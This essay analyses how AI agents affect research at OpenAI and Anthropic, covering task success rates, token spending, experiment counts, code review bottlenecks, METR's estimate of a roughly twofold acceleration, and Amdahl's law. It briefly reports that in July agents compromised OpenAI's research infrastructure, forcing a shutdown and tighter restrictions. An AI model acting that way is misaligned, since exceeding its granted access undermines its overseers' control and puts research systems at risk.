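OpenAI also looked at how often agents finish the tasks that researchers give them. It grouped tasks by how long they would take a person and estimated the share that agents completed without human intervention.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded unaided at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models and delivers their answers to users.

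Because OpenAI could not check thousands of results by hand, it used an AI agent for a similar analysis in September. This agent estimated how long each task would take a person and looked for evidence of whether the agent doing the task had succeeded. OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes and data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The November comparison uses an updated method, so its figures are not a direct continuation of the September ones.

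Leaving out uncertain cases can change the reported success rate a lot. If agents clearly succeed at 30 tasks out of 100, clearly fail at 35, and have uncertain results on the other 35, the reported rate is 46 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30 to 65 percent. Failures may be easier to miss than successes, since a researcher who gives up on an agent and does the task by hand might never tell the agent that it failed.

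Counting only unaided successes is a strict test, because agents that need an occasional correction can still be very useful. Over the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Counting the tasks where people intervened as failures would cut the success rate by more than half. An intervention might be a short reply to an agent's question or the idea that made the task possible.

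The rise since March may also be partly due to changes in what researchers ask agents to do. OpenAI's time bands group tasks of similar length, but not necessarily of the same kind. If monitoring grew from 10 to 40 percent of the tasks in a band and replaced work on serving code, the band's average success rate would rise by 16 percentage points without any improvement in the agents. Researchers' use of agents for monitoring did grow notably during the first eight months of 2026, though OpenAI measured that growth in tokens, not tasks.

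People also learn which tasks suit an agent and how to describe them, so the company's gains come from its staff's skill as well as from better models.

Researchers may give agents harder work as the agents improve. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose almost tenfold in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's own researchers also began delegating longer and higher-level tasks. If the tasks within each time band became harder too, the increase in success rates understates how much the agents improved. OpenAI acknowledges that its figures do not separate changes in the agents' ability from changes in what people delegate.

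The choice of tasks can greatly affect estimates of how long a task AI can complete. Anthropic's Economic Index (2026), a series of studies of how people use Claude, estimated the task length at which Claude succeeds half the time. It was about 3.5 hours of human work when businesses used Claude through their own software, and about 19 hours in conversations on Claude's website. On METR's fixed set of tasks, it was about two hours. People choose work they expect Claude to manage, and in a conversation they can break a long task into steps and correct mistakes along the way.

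OpenAI's 46 percent and Anthropic's 26 percent cover different sets of tasks, so they don't show that OpenAI has automated more of its research. OpenAI's figure covers only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, while Anthropic's covers all the measured work, including tasks that people did mostly themselves. If OpenAI's researchers delegated 30 percent of their two-to-four-hour tasks, agents would complete about 14 percent of all such tasks unaided. If they delegated 60 percent and the success rate stayed the same, agents would complete about 28 percent, but the published figure would still be 46 percent. The two companies also use different standards. If someone corrects an agent once during a task, Anthropic can still count the task as led by Claude, but OpenAI can't count it as an unaided success.

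OpenAI could measure the agents' improvement more directly by saving a random sample of the tasks that researchers delegated in March and giving them to later agents with the same files and instructions. A change in the tasks could not then explain a higher success rate. But the sample would gradually become less typical of the company's research, so OpenAI would also need to report the share of current work that researchers delegate and the hours they spend checking the results.

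## Do more agents, code and experiments mean more results?

An agent can complete its task without advancing research. It may repair a program that nobody runs again, or run an experiment whose result everyone could have guessed. Judging agents' effect beyond a single task therefore requires separating inputs, activity and results. Inputs are what a company puts into research, such as staff hours, money, tokens and agent running time. Activity is what people and agents do with them, such as changing code and running experiments. Results are things that people later use, such as a training method used in the next model or a feature that customers keep using.

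Most published figures measure inputs or activity, because companies can count these automatically. OpenAI's November 2026 report lists lines of code and numbers of experiments under "Outputs". METR (2026) instead judges research output by the abilities of finished models, which nobody can measure until the models exist. METR also warns that accounts of AI's contributions to research mostly describe successes, so they are hard to generalize from.

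### How much OpenAI's researchers use agents

OpenAI values its researchers' use of agents at the list prices that outside customers pay for the same tokens. The median was $14 per researcher per day in late March 2026, according to Tunguz, an investor who blogs about technology, and $162 in July, according to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology news site.

| 2026 | Median use per researcher per day, at list prices | Average agent-workdays per researcher per day |
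|---|---|---|
| Late March | $14 | Below 1 |
| July | $162 | – |
| Mid-August | Over $600 | 3.1 |
| October | $2,400 | 5.7 |

Median coding-agent use at OpenAI rose about 170-fold in less than seven months. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, published by Epoch AI in early October, estimated the recent growth rate with breakpoint fits, which let the growth rate change at certain dates. Doubling monthly from $600 in mid-August gives $2,400 in mid-October, the figure OpenAI later reported.

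Growth this fast can't last long. Another year of it would take the median to almost $10 million per researcher per day. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that OpenAI's total spending on computing grows about threefold a year, and the world's capacity for running agents 4.6-fold. Spending on agents can grow faster than total computing spending for a while by taking capacity from experiments and customers, but that becomes expensive.

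Spending can also rise without any increase in work. If researchers switch to a model that costs three times as much per token, spending triples for the same number of tokens. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, guessed that a new internal model caused a jump in the spending chart in late July.

The median doesn't reflect how much the heaviest users consume, though they account for much of the total. In mid-August, a tenth of OpenAI's research staff each used more than $7,000 of tokens a day. They add at least $700 to the average per researcher, which is more than the median. So when the median quadruples in two months while average running time less than doubles, ordinary researchers may just be catching up with the heaviest users.

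### Why 3.1 agent-workdays is not threefold productivity

An agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts OpenAI's August figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday into 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human workday. The total can exceed eight hours because people run several agents at once, and those agents start other agents whose time also counts. According to The Rundown AI, by October more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once. OpenAI reported that in June the top 1 percent of daily users across the whole company were generating more than 60 agent-hours a day.

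An hour of agent running time does not equal a fixed amount of human work. Suppose a researcher sets four agents to work on the same bug for two hours each and keeps the best fix. The agents ran for a total of eight hours, or one agent-workday. If the researcher could have fixed the bug by hand in three hours, the agents did three hours' worth of human work. Another agent might take ten minutes, or about 0.02 agent-workdays, to write a program that would take a person all day.

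Total running time can fall when agents improve. For example, a new model that does the same tasks in half the time would halve the number of agent-workdays.

The figure also leaves out the human time that agents use. In the bug example, somebody has to read four repairs to choose one. Tunguz compares agents that run all night to a factory's second and third shifts, where the company pays for more hours but may get a lot of scrap. OpenAI staff complained in interviews about "AI slop", the careless or useless material that agents produce in bulk.

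### What a company's spending shows about value

At $2,400 a day, the median researcher would use about $550,000 of tokens in a year of 230 working days. A company's willingness to spend that much might suggest that the tokens are worth it.

Economists make this argument more precisely. Suppose agents cost $100 a day each, and the first is worth $500 a day to a researcher, the second $300, the third $150 and the fourth $60. A sensible company pays for three, spending $300 a day for $950 of value. It stops when the next agent would be worth less than it costs, and the earlier agents are worth more than the last one it pays for, so the total value must exceed the total spending. On this reasoning, $2,400 a day would be a lower bound on what agents are worth to the median researcher.

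The argument works best for a company that buys its agents. OpenAI makes its own, and Mink notes in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that list prices do not show what the agents cost OpenAI. List prices normally have to cover model development and some profit as well as computing. If computing costs only $40 per agent, the company in the example should also run the fourth agent, which is worth $60. At list prices, its accounts would then show $400 of use, including $100 for the fourth agent, although it had spent only $160.

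The true cost of running agents depends on what else the company could do with the machines. If they would otherwise sit idle overnight, the cost is little more than the electricity. If customers are waiting to pay full price for the same capacity, the company gives up that revenue, and the list price is about the right estimate of the cost. If the machines could instead run a promising experiment, the cost may be higher still.

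Researchers also may not pay for the agents they use. Someone with unlimited free agents might run ten, even if the last six add nothing. At $100 each, the company would spend $1,000 for $1,010 of value, and an eleventh agent would put it at a loss. An AI company might tolerate this because its staff find faults in a product it sells, or because it wants them to practice with tools it expects to be much better in a year.

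The speed of the growth is another reason to doubt the argument, which assumes that a company has already found the right amount to spend. If the right amount in October was $2,400, then either agents or researchers' skill in using them improved enormously in two months, or researchers were using far too few agents in August. They may also have been using too many in October. The trend is good evidence that researchers find agents useful enough to keep asking for more, but we can't infer from it how much more research they get done.

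According to a dev.ua headline, one Microsoft employee used $28,000 of AI in a month, and the company is now imposing token limits. That is about $1,300 per working day, little more than half of what the median OpenAI researcher used in October. Microsoft's managers presumably doubt that the heaviest use is worth the money. But managers find it hard to tell valuable work from wasteful work, so a limit can stop both.

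### More code and more experiments

OpenAI says its researchers are contributing code faster and running more experiments. Experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026 and in August reached their highest level since the company began tracking them in January 2025. Codex use increased over the same period, but OpenAI notes that its computing capacity also grew significantly.

This is a serious complication, because experiments need machines. If the machines available for research are always busy, then

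experiments per person = computing capacity per person ÷ average capacity used per experiment

If computing capacity per person doubles and each person runs 2.5 times as many experiments, the extra machines account for a factor of 2. The remaining factor of 1.25 means that the average experiment uses 20 percent less capacity than before. Agents may have caused this reduction, perhaps by noticing crashed runs sooner and wasting less machine time. But researchers may also have chosen smaller experiments, which often yield less information.

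If machines used to sit idle while people wrote code, agents could have a much larger effect by keeping them busy. To tell these cases apart, OpenAI would need to publish the share of its research capacity in use and the typical size of an experiment.

The number of experiments a company runs is a poor measure of their importance, as events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 illustrate. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It paused reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Until August 6, most of the computing for reinforcement learning experiments on its Astra models went to testing the new safety and security measures.

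On August 7, OpenAI restricted Astra again because of early evidence that the model might have critical cyberattack abilities. In the workloads OpenAI analyzed, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell 59.2 percent over the following week. Researchers moved other work onto the freed machines, and the allocation to other models rose 17.2 percent, making up about 85 percent of the loss. Those percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total computing, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent.

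Experiments per experimenter nevertheless reached a record in August. Researchers had found other uses for the machines, though presumably less valuable ones than their first choices. An index of activity can therefore stay high, or even rise, while a company's most important project is held up.

### Why four times the experiments may give far fewer than four times the findings

People usually test their best ideas first. When experiments take fewer resources, people also test less promising ideas, so the share of tested ideas that work falls.

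Suppose a team used to run 100 experiments a year, and 10 of the ideas it tested were real improvements. Its tests detect 80 percent of real improvements but also make 5 percent of useless ideas look good by chance, so the team found 8 real improvements and 4.5 false ones a year on average. With agents, it runs 300 more experiments a year, but only 2 percent of the additional ideas are real improvements.

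| | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 100 | 400 |
| Real improvements found | 8 | 12.8 |
| False improvements found | 4.5 | 19.2 |
| Apparent improvements to check | 12.5 | 32 |

The team runs four times as many experiments and finds 1.6 times as many real improvements. It also has about two and a half times as many apparent improvements to check, most of which are now false. If it has no more time or computing capacity for checking than before, it may adopt fewer real improvements.

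The team could have agents repeat each promising experiment before anyone reviews the result. A second independent test with the same error rates would cut the 19.2 false improvements to about 1, while keeping about 10 of the 12.8 real ones. The repeat takes relatively little compute when the experiments are small. For ideas that matter only in the largest training runs, a second test may take more compute than the team has.

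Good research judgment can also reduce the number of experiments. A researcher who works out from theory that an idea will fail does not need to test it, and the company loses nothing by skipping the experiment.

Checking can lag behind production, as a recent case in mathematics shows. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day, according to The Rundown AI, it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and other work that relied on it. It revised fourteen more the same day and made further corrections later in the month. Many of the results came with formal versions that a computer can check, which makes mistakes unusually easy to catch in mathematics. No similar check exists for the claim that a training method will work at a larger scale.

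### How review and testing absorb the gains at ordinary technology companies

Most technology companies do not train large models, so a shortage of compute for experiments matters less to them. After their engineers write code, it still has to be reviewed, tested and released to customers. Demirer and colleagues found that AI tools increase the amount of code far more than the number of releases, which suggests that these later stages limit much of the gain.

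In a simple example, each engineer has 32 hours a week for software. Each change takes three hours to write and one hour for a colleague to review. If engineers spend as much time reviewing others' changes as others spend reviewing theirs, each engineer finishes eight changes a week.

| | Hours to write | Hours to review | Attempts per accepted change | Accepted changes a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
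| Without agents | 3 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| With agents, review as before | 1 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| With agents, slower review | 1 | 2 | 1 | 10.7 |
| With agents, slower review and a fifth of attempts rejected | 1 | 2 | 1.25 | 8.5 |

Agents make writing code three times faster in every case, but the increase in accepted changes ranges from 7 to 100 percent. Review might take longer because AI's code is wordier, or because neither the reviewer nor the submitter wrote it, so nobody can easily explain why it works the way it does.

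Code with subtle faults is especially hard to review. A reviewer can reject a program that crashes immediately within seconds, but one that fails only on the last day of a leap year can pass both review and tests. Tunguz cites a survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers that also sells software to companies, in which 66 percent of developers complained of AI code that was almost right and only 29 percent trusted AI tools. The survey measures opinions, not how often such faults reach customers.

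Waiting time can grow much faster than the amount of code. Suppose a team can review an average of ten changes a day, and changes arrive at random and vary in length. In the simplest model of a queue, a change spends an average of

1 ÷ (10 − arrivals per day)

days waiting and under review. With eight arrivals a day, that is half a day. With 9.5, it is two days. A 19 percent increase in code has made each change take four times as long to get through. With eleven arrivals a day, the queue never stops growing until the team reviews faster or people submit less. An engineer whose change is stuck may start something else, which adds to the queue.

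Testing many changes together causes a similar problem. If each change has a 2 percent chance of breaking the shared program, a batch of ten will fail about 18 percent of the time, and a batch of fifty about 64 percent. When a batch fails, someone has to find the faulty change while the others wait. Smaller batches fail less often, but the company has to run its tests more often, which costs money and may also cause a queue.

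Bugs that get merged create more work later. Suppose a change takes two hours to make, and one in ten changes causes a bug that takes four hours to fix. The average time per change, including repairs, is 2.4 hours. If agents cut the initial time to 1.2 hours but one in five changes now causes a bug, the average is 2 hours. The speedup is therefore 1.2, but measuring only the time up to the merge would give 1.67. Each repair is also usually a new pull request, so a team that makes more mistakes can appear more productive when pull requests are counted as output.

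A study by He and colleagues found evidence of this delayed harm in open-source projects that adopted Cursor. The code became more complex and drew more warnings from software that checks for likely faults. Both increases outlasted the initial burst of output, and the researchers linked them to the later slowdown. Warnings are an imperfect measure of quality because many are harmless, and open-source volunteers may be less careful than a company that loses money when its product fails.

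More code can still be worth having even if much of it is unimportant. Redwood Research argued in October 2025 that AI produces a lot of very low-value code, and a reader reasonably asked why this would be true of code that engineers commit to a company's main repositories. That code has usually passed some review, but reviewers mostly check whether a change works and is safe to merge. They rarely ask whether anyone needed it, so a correct and well-tested dashboard will pass even if nobody opens it.

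Agents can also speed up the later stages by writing tests, reviewing changes and tracing faults. dev.ua reports that requests to OpenAI's internal technical support have fallen by more than half since January, which suggests that agents are good at tracing faults. In the table above, halving the two-hour review in the third row would bring accepted changes back to 16 a week. But an agent reviewing another agent's work may miss the same errors. If the first agent misunderstood an ambiguous customer request, the reviewer may read the request the same way and approve the wrong program.

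A company can check whether it has overcome these limits by tracking individual pieces of work through to their results. For software, it could record the time from request to release, the hours spent on repairs, and the share of new features that customers still use three months later. An AI developer could record how many experiments changed a decision and how many of the resulting methods went into a main training run. These figures would be much harder to inflate than token counts by running more agents, but they take longer to collect, and people would have to agree on what counts as a changed decision.

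## Is AI research itself getting faster?

The speed at which a company's AI models improve is a better guide to the pace of its research than the amount of code it writes, because a finished model includes the methods that worked and not the failed experiments. But improvement in models takes longer to observe, and it reflects every change at the company, including changes in staff, computers and training methods, not just its use of AI.

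To measure the speed of AI research, researchers score successive models on a capabilities index, fit a line through the scores and look for a date after which the line becomes steeper. The best-known index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from more than fifty benchmarks.

### What an index point means

A single benchmark is useful for only a few years, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. An index joins many benchmarks together. In the simplest version, each model has an ability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D, and the model's expected score is

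score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. A model one unit above that difficulty scores 73 percent, and a model two units above it scores 88 percent. A computer finds the values of ability (C) and difficulty (D) that best fit all the known scores, so two models can be placed on the same scale even if they were never scored on the same benchmark.

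The index becomes less precise when the best models score close to 100 percent on its benchmarks. A model four units above a benchmark's difficulty scores 98.2 percent and a model five units above it scores 99.3 percent, a difference that a few faulty questions could hide. Anthropic's benchmarks are approaching this point.

The distance between ECI scores also depends on the formula. The essay *General capability* compares the ECI to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. This is a problem for any claim that the rate of progress has doubled. Suppose a company's best models score 100, 110 and 130 at the start of three successive years. The gain doubles from 10 points in the first year to 20 in the second. If a different assumption about the hardest benchmarks shrinks the second gain to 12 points, the same test results show a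 speedup of only a fifth.

### What a steeper line can mean

An analyst who suspects that progress sped up on a certain date can fit

score = a + bt + cs

where t is the time since the start of the data and s is the time since the suspected break, which is zero before it. The old rate of progress is b, the new rate is b + c, and the acceleration is (b + c) ÷ b. If a company's models used to gain 10 points a year and now gain 19, the acceleration is 1.9.

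A single large jump can look like a lasting acceleration. Suppose a company gains 10 points a year, releases one model 8 points above its trend, and then returns to gaining 10 points a year. In the year that includes the jump, it gains 18 points, which is 1.8 times the old rate. Over that year and the next, it gains 28 points, or 1.4 times the old rate. The apparent acceleration keeps shrinking as more models appear.

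The measured speed of progress also depends on whether we use the dates when models were finished or the dates when they were released. If a company used to hold finished models back for three months and now releases them immediately, two models that it finished 15 months apart will come out only 12 months apart, and progress will seem 1.25 times as fast as it was.

Analysts usually look at the scores before choosing the date when they think progress sped up, so they may pick the start of a lucky run. Epoch AI tries to avoid this by fitting several kinds of curve and comparing how well each predicts scores left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined this way, including the ECI. In simulations, Epoch AI could reliably detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but real benchmark scores may be less regular than simulated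 ones.

These methods can show that progress sped up without showing why. Epoch AI estimates that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, when AI agents could do little research. The acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning. So a new training method can evidently almost double the pace of progress without much help from agents.

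### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and on November 5 it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

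METR saw benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released, but did not ask to try those models itself. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it also learned when each model had become available to most Anthropic employees. Those dates put released and unreleased models on the same timeline and avoid the error that a change in release delays would cause.

The main calculation used AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR compared growth since October 2025 with growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

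| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

A rate of 1.9 means that Anthropic's models made almost two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year. The 95 percent interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale, which matter at least as much. When METR changed the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well, so we can't tell from the scores alone which is right.

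METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, so their scores would distort the comparison. A company that began to tune its models more heavily would also see its index score rise faster without doing better research.

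Anthropic might also have made less progress than normal before October 2025, in which case a return to its normal pace would look like an acceleration.

A one-time jump became less plausible as METR added newer models. Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, points out that Mythos Preview appeared to represent about six months of progress in 2.2 months on Anthropic's index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), argues that someone who looked only at public models could see a jump at Mythos with the same rate of progress before and after it. The unreleased models do not fit that pattern. Including the newest ones raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an Anthropic system card, to 1.9.

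Later models also give some support for choosing October 2025 as the break. If the acceleration had been due to chance, they should have pulled the estimate back toward 1, but they did not. However, there are few of these models and they share much of their code and training data, so they don't amount to many independent tests.

The result surprised some forecasters. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Because METR is an outside team and found more acceleration than it expected, its hopes or fears are less likely to have biased its reading of the data.

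METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and a result that someone can grade. Benchmarks consist largely of such tasks, and reinforcement learning works best on them because a computer can often check the answer. A company could therefore double its progress on benchmarks while improving more slowly at choosing what to research or managing a vague project. News reports tended to omit this qualification. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens by saying that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

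### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

Training on more computing power could explain Anthropic's acceleration, but only if its training compute grew faster after October 2025 than before. Training compute was already growing before then, and steady growth produces a steady slope.

Industry-wide figures give a rough idea of what it would take to double the pace of AI progress. Epoch AI estimates that better software cuts the training compute needed for a given capability about sixfold each year. Globaia, a site that charts AI progress, puts growth in compute at fivefold a year. Together these are equivalent to a thirtyfold yearly increase in compute, which researchers call growth in "effective compute". If index scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, making two years of progress in one would require a 900-fold increase. If software still improved only sixfold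 that year, training compute would have to grow 150-fold.

Anthropic showed METR data on the compute used in each kind of training, so METR did not have to rely on such rough figures. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

If training compute kept growing fivefold, software would have to make up the difference by improving 180-fold in a year instead of sixfold. On a logarithmic scale, that is 2.9 times the old rate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaches a similar figure, perhaps 2.5 to 3. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

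Better software can come from AI assistance, but also from more staff, better ideas or more compute for experiments. METR judged that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. It thought that by October 2026 AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. These judgments are compatible because the cause of fast progress can change while the pace stays the same. For instance, a new training method might produce a year of quick gains, and agents might then keep progress fast as those gains run out.

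On the simplest reading, a twofold acceleration that is 80 percent due to AI means that, without the additional help from AI, Anthropic would have progressed 1.2 times as fast as before. METR called the 80 percent figure a subjective guess with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind it.

Interviewees explained how AI could have this effect but disagreed about its size. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because an idea took a day or two to implement, and now they try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speedup. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share of the speedup. In informal Slack polls, they put their own speedup at about twelvefold on average, which METR treated as very loose evidence. METR also found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant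 contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw early signs of such contributions.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli thinks METR gave AI too much credit for Anthropic's acceleration. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli points out that researchers who can test more ideas need more machines to test them on. Anthropic would therefore have a strong incentive to expand its experiment compute as AI made its researchers faster. Counting this expansion separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50 percent.

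Tadepalli uses a model in which, when research labor and experiment compute grow together, labor accounts for 55 percent of the effect and experiment compute for the other 45. If all of METR's 80 percent came from such joint growth, a rough calculation puts AI's contribution through labor at 44 percent. METR's finding about training compute does not settle whether experiment compute contributed, since a company can run more experiments without making its main training runs grow faster.

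But an incentive to buy machines is weaker evidence than a record of buying them, and Anthropic may not have been able to get as many as it wanted. The meaning of "due to AI" is also unclear. If Anthropic expanded its experiments because AI had made its researchers faster, AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration too. Tadepalli's way of dividing the credit is more useful for deciding whether to restrict experiment compute, because it suggests that a limit would slow research even if agents kept improving.

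The blogger nostalgebraist raises a more basic objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, which is that Anthropic may simply have caught up with OpenAI. The 2024 acceleration in the ECI came mainly from OpenAI, whose rate of progress roughly doubled when it began training reasoning models. Anthropic's rate did not speed up then, but it roughly doubled in late 2025, which is visible even in public scores. Each company therefore sped up once, by a similar factor, and the overall frontier is not moving four times as fast as before 2024. Perhaps the training methods that sped up OpenAI took a year longer to speed up Anthropic.

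This fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025, but not its view that AI was the main cause a year later. If Anthropic was catching up, its progress should settle at the new rate, as OpenAI's apparently did, but if AI is doing more of the research with each new model, progress should keep accelerating. One year of scores, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9, is too little to tell a steady new rate from a rising one.

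The trend across developers offers a partial check. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. This steady rise gives no sign that agents sped up progress across the whole frontier during that period. But the newest scores are above the trend. Globaia puts the current record at 174, while a rise of 14 points a year from the scores of OpenAI's first reasoning models in late 2024 would have reached 167 to 169 by early November 2026. The record is therefore four to six months ahead of that trend. This may be the first sign of faster progress at the frontier, or just one unusually good model, since the uncertainty in a single score can be several points.

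Research also takes time to reach a finished model. Agent use at OpenAI grew fastest in the summer and fall of 2026. Much of any effect on OpenAI's models would therefore appear only later.

### Why a factor of two matters

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage the dangers of more capable models, Anthropic commits to watching for a threshold at which AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress. As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, Anthropic reaches this threshold when it observes or expects its overall progress to be twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating research, rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

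The threshold is meant as an early warning. A company whose research goes twice as fast has less time to test each model before the next one arrives, even if people still direct all the work. METR had criticized Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking this possibility and focusing mainly on whether AI could fully automate research.

Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14, covering the period to July 15. The company concluded that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report, notes that the company was less confident in that rating because its models had become too capable for its best tests.

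METR read a private version, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate the acceleration implied by one leading indicator, and got 1.97. METR thought that describing this as roughly 2 would have been more informative than describing it as less than 2.

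The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these measurements, so a company that treats 2 as a sharp line can land on either side of it by choosing a different reasonable method. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

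In its early November filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, based on METR's assessment and the policy's wording.

The answer depends partly on the baseline. The policy uses the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, while METR used the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. If that period included a slow stretch, Anthropic's fastest earlier rate was higher than METR's baseline, and the acceleration is smaller by the policy's standard than METR estimated. But Anthropic's staff said in August 2025 that they used Claude in 59 percent of their work. If Claude had already sped up research by then, METR's baseline is too high and the full effect of AI is larger than its estimate.

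The policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause, and METR's 80 percent would easily meet that standard. Tadepalli's lower figure might meet it too, unless Anthropic counts the growth in experiment compute as an acceleration in "other inputs".

### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, but METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose where redactions affected them. METR reports that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

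Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. This evidence would help most with the disputes over the cause. Estimates of algorithmic progress, for example, might show whether Anthropic gained mainly from a one-time change in training or from a steady flow of improvements. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't see the analysis behind this finding either.

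METR acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgment much more than is ideal. Most of the team, but not all, endorsed the figure of about 2. METR accepted no payment from Anthropic but used free tokens, mostly to analyze data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that it might lose access to companies in the future if it criticized redactions. Partway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities.

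Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, replied that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to speed up their own research. This concern is reasonable on both safety and commercial grounds.

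Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but preferred a redacted assessment to none. He suggests that Congress subpoena the full version, which would let lawmakers check METR's reasoning without giving it to Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic could also publish the details after a delay, once they are less useful to rivals. Brinsa, however, sees delay as part of the problem, because an unreleased model may already be helping to build its successor while the public is still judging the previous one.

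## How much faster does research go when only the labor speeds up?

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about twelve times faster, while METR judged that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The staff may be overestimating their speedup. But even if they are right, progress would speed up less than they do, because research also depends on things that AI has not made faster.

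### The part that stays slow

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that can use them. If a fraction p of the work goes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole goes

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

times faster. Programmers call this Amdahl's law, and it works equally well for people. Suppose agents speed up 60 percent of a researcher's working time tenfold. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 46, 40 for the part that agents don't help with and 6 for the rest, so it goes about 2.2 times faster.

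If the agents become a hundred times faster than a person instead of ten, the project takes 40.6 hours and the speedup rises only to 2.5. It can't go higher, because the other 40 hours remain. Halving those 40 hours would help much more. Even with agents that are only ten times faster, the project would take 26 hours, a speedup of 3.8.

Better AI can therefore help in two ways, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates in a formal model. AI can do more research with each unit of computing, and it can shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. In Amdahl's formula, only the second raises the maximum speedup. If that share falls from 40 to 20 percent, the maximum rises from 2.5 times to 5 times.

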